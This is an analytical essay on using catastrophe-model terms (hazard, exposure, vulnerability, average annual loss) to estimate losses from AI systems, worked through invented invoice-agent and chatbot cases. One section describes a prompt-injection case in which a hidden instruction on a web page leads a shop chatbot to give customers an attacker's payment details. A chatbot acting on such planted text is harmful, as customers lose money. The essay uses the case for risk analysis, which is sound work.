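# Keeping hazard intensity, exposure and vulnerability separate in models of AI risk

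## How catastrophe models divide a loss into three parts

A catastrophe model is a computer program that estimates how much damage rare and severe events could do to a given collection of property, and how likely a loss of each size is. Insurers, the main users, rely on these models to price policies, decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and check whether they could survive a bad year. Modellers first built them for property in the path of storms and earthquakes and have since extended the method to terrorism, pandemics and cyber attacks. All of these models divide a loss in roughly the same way. Its size depends on the hazard (how strong the event is where it strikes), the exposure (what lies in its path) and the vulnerability (how easily that property is damaged).

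Anyone who wants to estimate losses from AI systems this way has to sort the causes of those losses into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Many causes are easy to sort, but three can fit under any of these headings: how widely firms deploy a system, how autonomously it acts, and what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. Analysts may classify these differently, and an analyst who puts one effect under two headings will count it twice. The headings therefore need exact definitions before anyone applies them to AI. Storm models are a good source for these definitions because modellers have been arguing over them for more than thirty years.

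Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in August 1992, made insurers take catastrophe models seriously. According to The Actuary's *Insights* (2025), insurers had been using rules of thumb, such as doubling the largest loss on record, which gave them reserves of about $8 billion. Within days of landfall, a small Boston firm, AIR Worldwide, estimated the insured loss at $13 billion. The final figure was near $16 billion, and at least 11 insurers failed.

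Doubling the old record was crude, but a more careful use of past losses would have run into trouble too. Severe storms are rare in any one place, so the record is short. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* (Verisk now owns AIR) explains that the record also becomes outdated, because the number of buildings changes, as do their values, materials and repair costs. Past losses depend on both the storms and the towns they hit. The storms are still informative, but the towns have changed, and the only way to use the storm information without the outdated towns is to model the two separately.

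### One storm, from landfall to claim

The model starts with an event set, also called an event catalog, of tens of thousands of simulated storms that are all physically plausible, though most have never happened. *Catastrophe Risk* (Clark, Manghnani and Chang, 2025), a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook, lists what the catalog records for a tropical cyclone: the point of landfall, the peak wind speed and the radius of the strongest winds. Each storm also has a rate of occurrence, which modellers estimate statistically where the historical record is long enough. Where it is not, they rely on scientific studies and expert opinion. One storm in the catalog might have a rate of 0.01 a year, or once a century on average.

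Next the model calculates the wind speed at each building the storm reaches. A hurricane weakens after it leaves the water because it loses its source of energy and rougher ground slows the air. Formulas for wind over water are well established, but there are few reliable measurements over land from past storms, so modellers also rely on judgement, as Clark and colleagues concede. In this storm, the wind speed at one house is 150 km/h.

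The exposure data is the insurer's record of what it covers. For the house, it includes the location, the cost to replace the building (say $400,000), how and when it was built, and who occupies it.

A damage function is a curve that gives the damage ratio, which is repair cost divided by replacement value, at each wind speed. Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models*, a primer on disaster finance, uses the example of 50% damage at sustained winds of 150 km/h. At that speed, a house with a replacement value of $400,000 loses $200,000. Different buildings need different curves, and one model can hold tens of thousands of them for combinations of construction type, occupancy and features such as shutters.

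The 50% is an average. Two identical houses in the same wind can suffer very different damage, for example if a tile from a neighbour's roof breaks a window in one of them and lets the wind inside. Modellers call this variation secondary uncertainty, and they call uncertainty about which storms will come, how often and how strong, primary uncertainty.

The model applies the terms of the insurance policy last. The ground-up loss is the loss before these terms apply. If it is $200,000 and the policy has a $20,000 deductible and a $150,000 limit, the insurer pays $150,000 and the owner bears the remaining $50,000. The same storm damage therefore produces different losses for the insurer and the owner. An estimate means little unless it specifies the harmed party, which is the person or organisation whose loss the model estimates.

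The program adds up the losses at every building the storm reaches, then does the same for every other storm in the catalog. The output insurers use most is the exceedance probability curve, which gives the chance that losses in a year will exceed any given amount. For instance, losses have a 1% chance of exceeding the 1-in-100-year loss in any year. The average annual loss is simpler and is enough for most of what follows.

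### The terms

A *hazard* is a source of potential harm, described by the frequency and intensity of its events. *Event frequency* is how often events of a given kind occur, usually per year. *Hazard intensity* is the strength of an event at the point where it reaches what it can harm, measured independently of the damage done. Models need both because a coast with frequent weak storms can have the same average loss as one with rare violent storms, but very different worst years.

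Frequency is easy to overlook, even in careful work. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026) multiplies damage ratio, replacement cost and annual rate to get an expected annual loss for each asset. For tornadoes and hail, the rate comes from storm reports. For the other eight hazards, including earthquakes and floods, the paper uses a single scenario and sets the rate to 1. It warns that these figures are damage given the scenario, not a true yearly loss. Ranking all ten hazards by the "annual loss" column would therefore compare hail damage in an average year with damage from a single earthquake scenario.

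The definition of intensity includes the condition "without reference to the damage done". Wind speed meets this condition because an instrument in an empty field can record it. Earthquake modellers have sometimes had to use estimates that do not, because records of ground motion in historical earthquakes are scarce. Clark and colleagues note that scientists have inferred intensity from the damage, using the Modified Mercalli scale. A town of weak buildings then makes an earthquake look stronger than it was. If a modeller feeds that estimate into a damage function for weak buildings, the model counts the buildings' weakness twice.

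A *footprint* is the set of places, firms or people that one event reaches, with the intensity at each. For the storm above, it is a map of wind speeds. *Exposure* is the people, assets or value that events could reach, counted whether or not they would be damaged. A concrete bunker on the beach is fully exposed to the hurricane even if it suffers little damage. *Vulnerability* is the share of an exposed asset's value lost at a given hazard intensity. The damage function gives the vulnerability at every intensity.

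Disaster-relief agencies use the same words more loosely. In PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, vulnerability takes in any physical, social, economic or environmental condition that makes a community more susceptible to harm. That suits a planner deciding where help should go. It cannot go into a multiplication, because it gives no number for a stated intensity. (AI risk frameworks have rival definitions of their own, which the next section compares.)

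### From three modules to four

The three components just defined differ from the three modules that catastrophe models traditionally had. *Catastrophe Modeling Insights*, a March 2026 Society of Actuaries report by Rohatgi, lists the classic modules as hazard, vulnerability and financial loss. Insurers' early risk estimates were coarse and regional, and exposure had no module of its own; the list of insured property was simply an input.

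Exposure, meaning what is at risk and where it is, became a fourth module when portfolios became more detailed and insurers began to attach coordinates to each building. Satellite images and digital property records made this practical. Clark and colleagues point out that storm surge risk depends on a building's distance from the coast and its height above the water, while earthquake risk depends on how close it is to an active fault. A regional total hides these differences between buildings. The data can still be rough (Clark and colleagues note that French insurers typically record the number of rooms instead of the insured value), and regulators now scrutinize its quality.

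Sources still count the modules of a catastrophe model differently. The Actuary listed three in August 2025. Clark and colleagues list four because they split the hazard into an event catalog and a set of intensity formulas, and they class exposure as the "key input" to the model. The loss calculation is the same either way. For AI losses, the financial module mostly drops out because there is often no insurance policy to apply, leaving hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

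Exposure and vulnerability overlap in one respect. A house's timber frame is recorded in the exposure data, but it determines how vulnerable the house is. Oasis LMF, an open platform for running catastrophe models, stores the two kinds of information separately. According to *Oasis File Formats*, each exposed item carries two keys, one for its position and one for its type. The exposure record shows that the frame is timber, and the vulnerability module holds the damage that a 150 km/h wind does to timber frames. An attribute stored with the exposure data can therefore still be part of vulnerability, and the same will hold for facts about the firms that use an AI system.

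### The formula and its assumption

For a catalog of events and a list of assets, the average annual loss is

$$\text{AAL} = \sum_{i} \lambda_i \sum_{k} V_k \, D_{t(k)}(h_{ik})$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the yearly frequency of event $i$, $V_k$ is the value of asset $k$, and $h_{ik}$ is the intensity of event $i$ at asset $k$'s location. $D_{t(k)}$ is the damage function for assets of that type, which returns the expected damage ratio. For each event, the formula multiplies each asset's value by the share of it that the event is expected to destroy, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the event's yearly frequency. The house contributes 0.01 × $400,000 × 0.5, or $2,000 a year, from that one storm.

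Academic models divide a loss in the same way. *Spatial risk measures and applications to max-stable processes* (2015) applies a damage function to an environmental variable such as wind speed and multiplies the resulting destruction percentage by the exposure at each point. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) does this for German windstorms and adds up the results across sites to get the loss from each event.

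The formula contains an assumption that is easy to miss. The damage function has a subscript for the type of asset and takes the local intensity as its argument. It has no subscript for the event. Once the local intensity and the asset type are known, nothing else about the event affects the expected damage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage ratio of } k \mid \text{event } i] = D_{t(k)}(h_{ik}) \quad \text{for every event } i$$

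Catastrophe models assume that a large, slow hurricane and a small, fast one cause the same expected damage to a house if both bring winds of 150 km/h to it. Oasis LMF's *Oasis Model Data Formats* shows how this assumption is built into the files. A footprint file links each event to intensities at different places. A vulnerability file links intensities to damage ratios for each asset type, without reference to the event. One of Oasis LMF's simulation programs first draws an intensity, then draws the damage from the function for that intensity.

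The assumption that an event affects damage only through its intensity is more reasonable than it looks, because the modeller chooses what counts as intensity. The measure must include everything about the event that matters for damage. If fast water does more harm than still water of the same depth, a flood model should measure both depth and current speed, and some do. *Fast return-level estimates for flood insurance via an improved Bennett inequality* (2023) makes the assumption explicit. Its flood model assumes that the earlier stages have accounted for all relevant variables, so it computes damage from water depth and vulnerability alone.

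That flood model also treats the losses at individual properties as independent of each other, given depth and vulnerability. The average annual loss does not depend on this assumption, because it is the sum of the properties' average losses even if neighbouring houses are always damaged together. But such correlation makes bad years worse and mild years milder, which matters a great deal to an insurer worried about insolvency. Oasis lets modellers put items into groups that share a random draw, so that their damage is correlated.

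The assumption about intensity can fail even for storms. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* uses one damage function for all events, but notes that if two storms of similar strength strike in quick succession, the second would probably cause a smaller loss because the first has already done some of the damage. That error is tolerable in a model of German windstorms. The errors are worse for AI systems, as discussed under breadth of deployment and double counting.

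### What the separation buys

The main benefit of this separation is that people can check the parts one at a time. In 1995, Florida's legislature created an expert body, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to judge the models that insurers use to set home insurance rates. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) requires the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial components to each be sound on their own, and it bars modellers from adjusting one to make up for faults in another. A model fails if its makers have tuned it without justification to match the losses from a particular past hurricane.

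The rule is this strict because errors can cancel. If a model overestimates wind speeds and its damage functions underestimate the damage at each speed, its total loss may still be right for the portfolio on which the modellers tested it. There is no reason to expect the errors to keep cancelling when an insurer with sturdier houses uses the model, or when someone uses it to estimate how much storm shutters would reduce losses. A good match on total losses is therefore weak evidence that the parts are right.

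One of the commission's forms tests the vulnerability part of a model separately. The commission gives every modelling firm the same wind speeds for an invented storm across 96 ZIP codes, and the same four reference buildings to place in each: a timber-frame house, a masonry house, a manufactured home and a twenty-storey concrete block. Each firm must report the damage ratio for each band of wind speed, from 41–50 mph up to 161–170 mph. Since the winds and buildings are fixed, any disagreement between two firms has to come from their vulnerability functions. Firms also list the assumptions behind their answers, including how long the wind blows, which a single wind speed leaves out.

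Each part of the model can be checked and replaced separately. *NatPar* (Assa, 2026) describes the purpose of the division as operational, since each block has its own data sources and controls, and exposure is often the block that changes fastest. Actuarial Post's *Insurers facing growing losses from Natural Catastrophes* reports Verisk's estimate that property exposure in the countries it models grew 7% a year from 2020 to 2024. An insurer can load this year's buildings without changing the storms. It can also run the same buildings against a competing storm catalog, or keep the buildings and storms the same and swap in the damage functions for houses with cross-bracing to see what a retrofit would save.

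The parts of the model work together only if they use the same units where they connect. In Oasis, the hazard and vulnerability modules connect through a shared intensity measure. The Florida form specifies one-minute sustained winds at a height of ten metres, because a curve fitted to those speeds will give wrong answers for three-second gusts. Hurricane modellers already had wind speed as a measure when they started, but someone has to choose the equivalent for an AI system. Much of the difficulty discussed in later sections comes from that choice.

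### An invoice agent as the running case

This section also uses four terms from AI research, none of which names a component. *Capability* is what an AI model can do when it tries, under stated test conditions. An *affordance* is any access, tool or permission that a deployment gives an AI system, such as the right to make bank transfers. *Autonomy* is how far an AI system acts without a person deciding or checking each step. A *disposition*, also called a propensity, is a model's tendency to act in a certain way when it has the opportunity.

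In an invented example, 1,000 firms use a vendor's AI agent to approve and pay invoices. The vendor ships a faulty update once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. The update reaches 600 of the firms, and each routes $1 million through the agent before anyone stops it. The agent sends 2% of that money to the wrong accounts. Of the 600 firms, 400 have no human check on payments and fail to recover 75% of the misdirected money. The other 200 have a check and fail to recover 25%. Only the firms are harmed, and no insurance covers their losses.

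| Firms reached | Value routed | Misdirected (2%) | Share not recovered | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 without a human check | $400m | $8m | 75% | $6m |
| 200 with a human check | $200m | $4m | 25% | $1m |
| All 600 | $600m | $12m | | $7m |

At 0.2 events a year, $7 million per event makes an average annual loss of $1.4 million.

The terms used for the storm fit this case fairly well. Event frequency is 0.2 a year. The footprint is the 600 firms, each with an intensity of 2%. The other firms that use the agent have an intensity of zero and add nothing to the loss. The exposure is $600 million, which is all the money that passed through the faulty agent, including the 98% that arrived where it should. Intensity is the share that went to the wrong place, measured when the money leaves and before anyone has tried to get it back. It therefore doesn't measure how well a firm copes,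 just as wind speed doesn't measure how strong a roof is.

Vulnerability is the unrecovered share of the misdirected money. The formula uses a damage ratio, the loss as a fraction of everything exposed, which here equals intensity times the unrecovered share. For a firm without a check, that ratio is 2% × 75%, or 1.5% of the money routed. For a firm with one, it is 2% × 25%, or 0.5%. The formula then gives 0.2 × ($400m × 0.015 + $200m × 0.005), which is $1.4 million again. One unrecovered share per type of firm is enough because the damage function is a straight line through zero, so doubling the share of money misdirected doubles the loss. Damage curves for buildings are typically S-shaped, with little damage at low wind speeds and then a steep climb, so no single percentage could replace the curve.

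The case also makes the independence assumption. A bug that sends 2% of payments to the wrong suppliers and a fraud that sends 2% to thieves have the same intensity, so the formula gives them the same loss. But a firm would expect to recover more money from the suppliers than from the thieves.

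## How AI risk frameworks assign the three roles

Several published frameworks sort AI risks into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They mostly define the three terms in the same general way, but they differ in how they classify particular facts about an AI system, such as how many people use it or how easily an attacker can trick it.

### Where breadth of use goes

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave an early version in a guide for researchers who work on existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They wrote it as an equation:

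$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

One AI risk framework illustrates the three roles with a chemical plant, in a way a catastrophe modeller would recognise. The owner can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, or the vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika define the hazard term as "hazard severity and prevalence" but leave prevalence undefined. It could mean how common the hazardous systems are, in which case a widely used model would have a larger hazard term and, because it reaches more people, a larger exposure term as well. Prevalence could also mean event frequency, but they suggest adding up risks by weighting each hazard by its probability, so frequency would then be counted twice.

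Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, took the three components from disaster research and put breadth of use mainly under exposure. Their example is recommender systems, which choose the videos and adverts people see. These may do little harm to any one person, but they reach everyone on very large platforms. By contrast, few people use social robots in elder care, and most of the robots' errors are minor, so the main concern is how vulnerable the users are.

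Hazard and exposure are harder to separate in Zanotti and colleagues' advice on general-purpose systems such as large language models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. They recommend limiting the contexts of use, for example by keeping language models out of medical diagnosis, and count this as reducing the hazard. They also recommend releasing a system to a limited number of users at first, and count this as reducing exposure. The two measures can have the same effect on a loss estimate, even though one limits the kind of use and the other limits the number of people.

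The vendor of the invoice agent could bar it from paying foreign suppliers, who receive 20% of the money at every firm. A faulty update would then affect $800,000 at each of 600 firms, or $480 million in total. By the reasoning of Zanotti and colleagues, this ban reduces hazard. The vendor could instead allow foreign payments but sell the agent to only 800 firms, which by the same reasoning reduces exposure. If the update still reached 60% of them, it would affect $1 million at each of 480 firms, again $480 million. Either measure would reduce the loss per event from $7 million to $5.6 million if the mix of firms with and without human checks stayed the same.

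Their label would be partly right if the agent made more mistakes with foreign suppliers than with domestic ones. The ban would then lower both the share of money misdirected (the intensity) and the amount routed (the exposure). They chose medical diagnosis because language models still invent facts and a misdiagnosis can be fatal, so it may be a similar case. A limit on contexts can therefore reduce the hazard, the exposure or both, and an analyst needs to know the error rates in the contexts it removes to tell which.

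MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, treats exposure as part of vulnerability, alongside sensitivity. Exposure is how far an organisation's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity is how much harm the organisation would suffer if the hazard occurred. The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each of 24 risks. They gave the highest ratings to information, finance and national security, and lower ratings to sectors that use less AI, such as accommodation and agriculture.

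A low score is therefore hard to interpret. A hotel chain might score low because it uses little AI, or because its staff could easily go back to pen and paper if the AI failed. In the first case the score should rise as soon as the chain adopts more AI, but in the second it might hardly move. Multiplying the score by the number of firms using AI would also count AI use twice.

Climate researchers have had the same dispute. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, used to include exposure in vulnerability. Its fourth assessment, in 2007, defined a system's vulnerability in terms of the climate change it was exposed to, its sensitivity and its capacity to adapt. The fifth assessment, in 2014, separated the two concepts. It defined vulnerability as a predisposition to suffer harm, which covers sensitivity and a lack of capacity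 to cope and adapt, and exposure as the presence of people or things in places where harm could occur.

The change matters when comparing studies from before and after it. A city on a flood plain with excellent defences could rank as highly vulnerable under the 2007 definition because of its location, but as much less vulnerable under the 2014 one, even if nothing in the city had changed. The MIT survey, which comes from another field, still nests exposure inside vulnerability, next to sensitivity, much as the IPCC did in 2007. This is only one example, but it suggests that others may not follow when a prominent body changes its definition.

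### Whose vulnerability it is

The MIT survey at least covers the vulnerability of those who suffer the harm, whereas *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, by Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), defines vulnerability as an internal weakness of the AI system. They reviewed 16 risk assessment frameworks from governments, companies and non-profit organisations. None of the frameworks specified which risk factors it considered, so Xia and colleagues classified the questions in each one. All 16 covered vulnerability, and 15 covered hazard and exposure.

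Under the C2AIRA definition, a framework can cover vulnerability with questions about defects in the AI, even if it has none about who would suffer most from them. One of the 16 frameworks is a World Economic Forum toolkit on AI for children. Zanotti and colleagues treat children, along with older adults, as the standard example of a vulnerable population, but the C2AIRA definition doesn't count a child's susceptibility to manipulation as vulnerability.

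The definition also makes the equation unusable for calculating losses. Xia and colleagues define exposure as the people, property and systems located where an AI-related hazard can affect them. The catastrophe formula multiplies each asset's value by the damage ratio for that type of asset. Multiplying a customer's savings by a chatbot's defect rate would not give the loss, because the defect rate does not measure the share of the savings the customer would lose.

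The frameworks place three facts differently:

| Framework | How widely people use AI | Weaknesses of the AI system | How easily people suffer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Exposure, and perhaps hazard through "prevalence" | Vulnerability | Vulnerability |
| Zanotti and colleagues | Hazard for contexts, exposure for users | Hazard | Vulnerability |
| MIT | Exposure, inside vulnerability | A separate risk on the list | Sensitivity, inside vulnerability |
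| Xia and colleagues | Exposure | Vulnerability | No heading of its own |

Most of the disagreement about the AI system's weaknesses arises because some authors treat the system as the source of harm and others treat it as the thing harmed. Hendrycks and Mazeika do both. They treat it as the thing harmed when they say that robustness research, which helps AI systems withstand attackers and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. They treat it as the source of harm when they say that alignment research, which tries to make systems less prone to dishonesty or seeking power, reduces hazard.

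Xia and colleagues have a similar difficulty with hazards, which they describe as arising from AI systems and also as external to them.

The habit of calling the system vulnerable probably comes from computer security. CyBOK's *Risk Management Governance*, part of a reference work on cyber security, uses "exposure" for the parts of a system open to attackers and "vulnerability" for the attributes of those parts that attackers could target. This works well when a company protects its own servers, because the company that owns the flawed server also loses the data. With AI, one firm often runs the flawed system while its customers suffer much of the damage.

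### A manipulated chatbot

A shop might use a chatbot that reads web pages to answer customers' questions. If an attacker hides an instruction on one of these pages, the chatbot could start telling customers to send their payments to the attacker's account.

If the analysis is about the chatbot, the hidden instruction is the hazard, and the chatbot is both exposed and vulnerable to it. If the analysis is about the customers, the false payment details are the hazard, the customers' money is the exposure, and their vulnerability is the share of that money they never get back. Both descriptions are accurate because they cover successive steps in the same chain of events. The mistakes come from combining some roles from one description with some from the other.

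Suppose attackers try this trick 100 times a year and succeed 10% of the time. Each success reaches 50 customers with $200 each at stake, and on average they lose half of it for good. The customers' yearly loss is

$$100 \times 10\% \times 50 \times \$200 \times 50\% = \$50{,}000$$

The 10% measures how easily attackers can manipulate the chatbot. For the customers, it is part of event frequency, because 10% of 100 attempts a year gives 10 harmful events. The 50% is the customers' vulnerability. Making the chatbot more robust would therefore lower the frequency of the hazard, while a bank that reversed more of the payments would lower the customers' vulnerability.

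An analyst who calls the 10% "vulnerability" can still get the right answer by multiplying each factor once. But the analyst may have no data on failed attempts, only a log of the 10 incidents in which customers received false details. Multiplying those incidents by the 10% "vulnerability" would count the chatbot's resistance twice. The estimated loss would then be $5,000, a tenth of the correct figure.

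The shop's own loss is a separate question, and might consist of refunds, legal fees and lost business. For that loss, the chatbot's weakness is a weakness in the shop's own property, which is the situation computer security terms were designed for.

### Vulnerability that depends on the attacker

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a standard for quantifying cyber risk, starts by specifying whose loss is being estimated. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, which defines FAIR's terms, measures every loss from the perspective of a "primary stakeholder", the party that bears it. If the shop is the primary stakeholder, its customers' losses count only when they cause the shop a loss, for instance through lawsuits. Measuring loss from one stakeholder's perspective is also useful for AI, as discussed under conventions.

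FAIR gives vulnerability an exact meaning, which differs from the one in catastrophe models. It is the probability that a threat event, such as an attempted break-in, becomes a loss event. Put another way, it is the probability that the force an attacker can apply (threat capability) is greater than the force the defences can withstand (resistance strength):

$$\text{Loss events per year} = \text{Threat events per year} \times P(\text{capability} > \text{resistance})$$

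The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology* gives the example of an employee who abuses privileged access to expose confidential information. If employees attempt this 0.1 times a year and each attempt has a 25% chance of causing a loss, the firm should expect 0.025 losses a year, or one every 40 years. FAIR calls the 25% chance vulnerability and treats the size of the loss as a separate term, whereas catastrophe models use vulnerability for the share of value lost.

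The Open Group explains resistance with a rope. The rope's strength rating is the same whether it holds 10 pounds or 2,000, but the chance that it breaks depends on the weight. A firm's vulnerability is like that chance, so it can rise without any change at the firm. If a firm's defences stop every weak attacker and no strong one, its vulnerability equals the share of attackers who are strong. When better tools raise that share from 50% to 80%, the firm's vulnerability also rises from 50% to 80%.

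A catastrophe model would record that change under hazard. Strong attacks would become more common, while the damage function would stay the same. FAIR's figure is in effect an average over the attackers a firm happens to face:

$$\text{FAIR vulnerability} = \sum_{h} P(\text{attack has strength } h) \times P(\text{loss} \mid \text{strength } h)$$

The first factor describes the attackers and the second describes the defences. FAIR's figure is convenient for estimating how often a firm will suffer a breach, because the firm can calculate it directly as the fraction of past attacks that succeeded. It is less useful when attackers change. If AI tools make next year's attackers stronger, last year's success rate will be too low, and the firm can't correct it using that number alone.

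Even with the two factors separated, cyber security lacks a good equivalent of wind speed. The Open Group acknowledges that security controls have no baseline scale comparable to pounds per square inch, so it rates them by the percentage of attackers they can resist. A password at the 80th percentile should resist about 80% of attackers. If all attackers improve, the same password resists fewer of them and its rating falls, so the rating depends on the attackers as well as the password.

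The Open Group has also tried to reduce confusion over the word "vulnerability" by accepting "susceptibility" as a synonym. The FAIR Institute welcomes this because security staff usually use "vulnerability" to mean a software flaw. A flaw is something to find and fix, and it has no value between 0% and 100% to put into an equation.

### Lists of risk sources

Some frameworks mostly avoid these disputes by not assigning the three roles. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide to help developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code has developers examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities. These include its propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate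 (state false things as fact), and its affordances.

The AI Act adds breadth of use to this list. The European Commission's *Recital 110* states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Everything on the list can raise a loss, but calling these things sources of risk doesn't specify how they raise it. For example, permission to pay invoices is an affordance that could make errors more frequent, increase the share of money that each error misdirects, or put more money within reach of an error. A modeller has to decide which of these effects the permission has, while a developer checking for dangers can list it without deciding.

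Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, go further by separating the source of a harm from what is harmed. They trace pathways from a system's capabilities, domain knowledge or affordances to harm to individuals, society or the biosphere. In the chatbot case, the chatbot would be at the start of the pathway and the customers at the end, which removes much of the ambiguity. Their method then estimates the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands. That makes sense where data are scarce, but a severity band can combine how many people an event reaches with how badly each one suffers.

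*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) assigns one of the three roles by treating model capabilities as hazards. Chin does so because the same capability can serve good or bad ends. A model with biological knowledge, for example, can help with medical research or with building a weapon. He concedes that there is "some subjectivity" in telling hazards from other sources of risk. The choice fits AI developers' practice of testing their models for dangerous capabilities. But a capability has no yearly frequency of its own, and it harms nobody until someone uses it or the system acts on it. Chin's pathways list the event, such as the release of a biological agent, separately from the capability. A loss model would need the event's frequency and intensity.

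### When loose usage is enough

Most of these authors did not intend their categories for calculation. Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction. Zanotti and colleagues present the three components as a way to break down particular risks and find ways to reduce them, not as a definition of risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog for general-purpose AI, presents its categories as a search aid, notes that some overlap, and leaves the choice of taxonomy to the reader.

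This is a good defence when the aim is to list possible measures. A team that asks in turn how to weaken a hazard, keep people out of its way and help them withstand it will probably think of more measures than a team that only asks how to make the AI safer. If one measure appears under two headings, the only drawback is a slightly longer list.

The defence also applies to an extension of the equation that Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest, which divides risk by people's ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. They warn that this ability might be zero if humanity lost control of a powerful AI system. The extension is a useful reminder to think about recovery, but it would be a mistake in a loss model. Zanotti and colleagues note that risk analysts usually treat the capacity to cope as part of vulnerability. In the invoice case, vulnerability already includes the share of misdirected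 money that firms fail to recover, so dividing by the ability to recover would count recovery twice.

Estimating how much a measure would save requires keeping exposure and vulnerability separate. Hendrycks and Mazeika put monitoring under exposure, which is right for a monitor that stops the faulty invoice agent after half the money has gone through. Exposure falls from $600 million to $300 million, and the loss per event falls from $7 million to $3.5 million. Another monitor might leave the agent running but flag wrong payments early enough for firms to recover more of them. If it halves the unrecovered shares, it also saves $3.5 million, but by reducing vulnerability. Together, the two monitors would leave a quarter of the original loss, or $1.75 million per event, but a team that filed both under "monitoring" and added the savings would conclude that they eliminate it.

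## Breadth of deployment

Wide deployment can raise losses, which is why Zanotti and colleagues advise starting with a limited number of users. But "widely deployed" can mean four things, and each belongs in a different part of the calculation.

| What "widely deployed" can mean | In the invoice case | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies or users able to cause harm | 1,000 agents | Size of the source, part of the hazard |
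| Occasions for harm each year | Updates the vendor ships | Event frequency |
| Share of deployments that one fault reaches | 60% | Footprint |
| Value that depends on the system | $1 million routed at each firm | Exposure |

The number of copies matters most when they can fail independently. If each of the 1,000 agents had a 1% chance a year of failing independently, a modeller should expect ten small events a year, each affecting one firm. With 2,000 agents, the modeller should expect 20 such events, each still affecting one firm. A faulty update, by contrast, is a single event however many agents receive it.

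Opportunities for harm can increase without any new customers. If the vendor ships ten updates a year and one in 50 is faulty, it ships 0.2 faulty updates a year, as in the running case. Shipping 20 a year at the same quality would double the average annual loss from $1.4 million to $2.8 million. New customers don't make faulty updates more frequent, because the vendor writes each update once for all customers.

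The vendor can also expose fewer firms to a fault without losing customers. It could send each update to 60 firms first and wait a week before sending it to the rest. A fault it catches that week costs $700,000 instead of $7 million, if the 60 firms have the usual mix of human checks.

Exposure can grow while the number of users stays the same. If a firm that pays invoices through an AI agent starts paying salaries through it too, the money passing through the agent might rise from $1 million to $2 million, but the firm is still one customer with one agent.

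### Doubling the reach of the invoice agent

Suppose the vendor doubles its customers to 2,000, with the same mix of firms, and a faulty update still reaches 60% of them. The update now reaches 1,200 firms, which route $1.2 billion, and the agent misdirects 2% of that, or $24 million. The 800 firms without a human check lose $12 million and the 400 with one lose $2 million, for a total loss per event of $14 million, twice the original $7 million.

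A modeller might also raise the intensity from 2% to 4% because the fault is now "more severe". This is an easy mistake to make with a risk rating in which wide reach raises the severity score. The estimate becomes $28 million, which counts the extra firms twice.

A firm without a human check loses $15,000 (2% of $1 million, with 75% unrecovered) whether the update reaches 600 firms or 1,200. In the mistaken model, the firm's loss rises to $30,000 when the update reaches 1,200 firms, although nothing about its own payments has changed.

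Exposure can be double-counted in the same way. The total of $1.2 billion already includes the additional firms, so multiplying it by a "reach factor" of two also gives $28 million. It is safer to store the value at each firm and use the footprint to determine how many firms to add up.

### Common faults and the worst years

When many firms rely on one model, their failures can coincide, as flood damage can among neighbouring houses. This needn't change the average annual loss, but it can make the worst years far worse.

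If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in any year and they fail independently, an average of ten fail per year, and in 99 years out of 100 no more than 18 do. If the only possible cause of failure is instead a shared fault that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and makes all 1,000 firms fail, the average is still ten per year. But that average comes from about 99 years with no failures for every year with 1,000.

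Real cases probably lie between these two. The middle row below shows a case in which a tenth of each firm's risk comes from the common fault and the rest from causes specific to that firm.

| Cause of failures | Average per year | Number not exceeded in 99% of years | Average in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 18 | about 19 |
| One-tenth common | 10 | 17 | about 116 |
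| All common | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

The third column is misleading on its own. An insurer that looked only at the number of failures not exceeded in 99% of years would conclude that the common fault is the safest of the three, because the fault is just rare enough not to affect that number. The average over the worst 1% of years, which actuaries call the tail value at risk, does reflect the fault.

Insurers normally reduce this uncertainty by covering more customers. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, works out the effect for companies that sell AI subscriptions with a usage cap, where the losses are the costs of heavy users. If users are independent, the spread of total cost relative to its average shrinks with the square root of the number of users. For the 1,000 firms above, the standard deviation is about 31% of the average, and for 100,000 firms it would be about 3%.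 If all the firms share a common fault, the standard deviation is about ten times the average, however many firms there are.

Gomes suggests modelling such shocks with copulas, which are mathematical functions that link separate probability distributions. With a copula, a modeller can leave each customer's own risk unchanged while making the bad outcomes more likely to coincide. There is no history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how strong the link should be, so Gomes sees no alternative to estimating it from cloud outages, compromised software suppliers and model updates that went wrong. The estimate matters because, in the middle row of the table, moving only a tenth of the risk to a common cause multiplies the average of the worst years by six.

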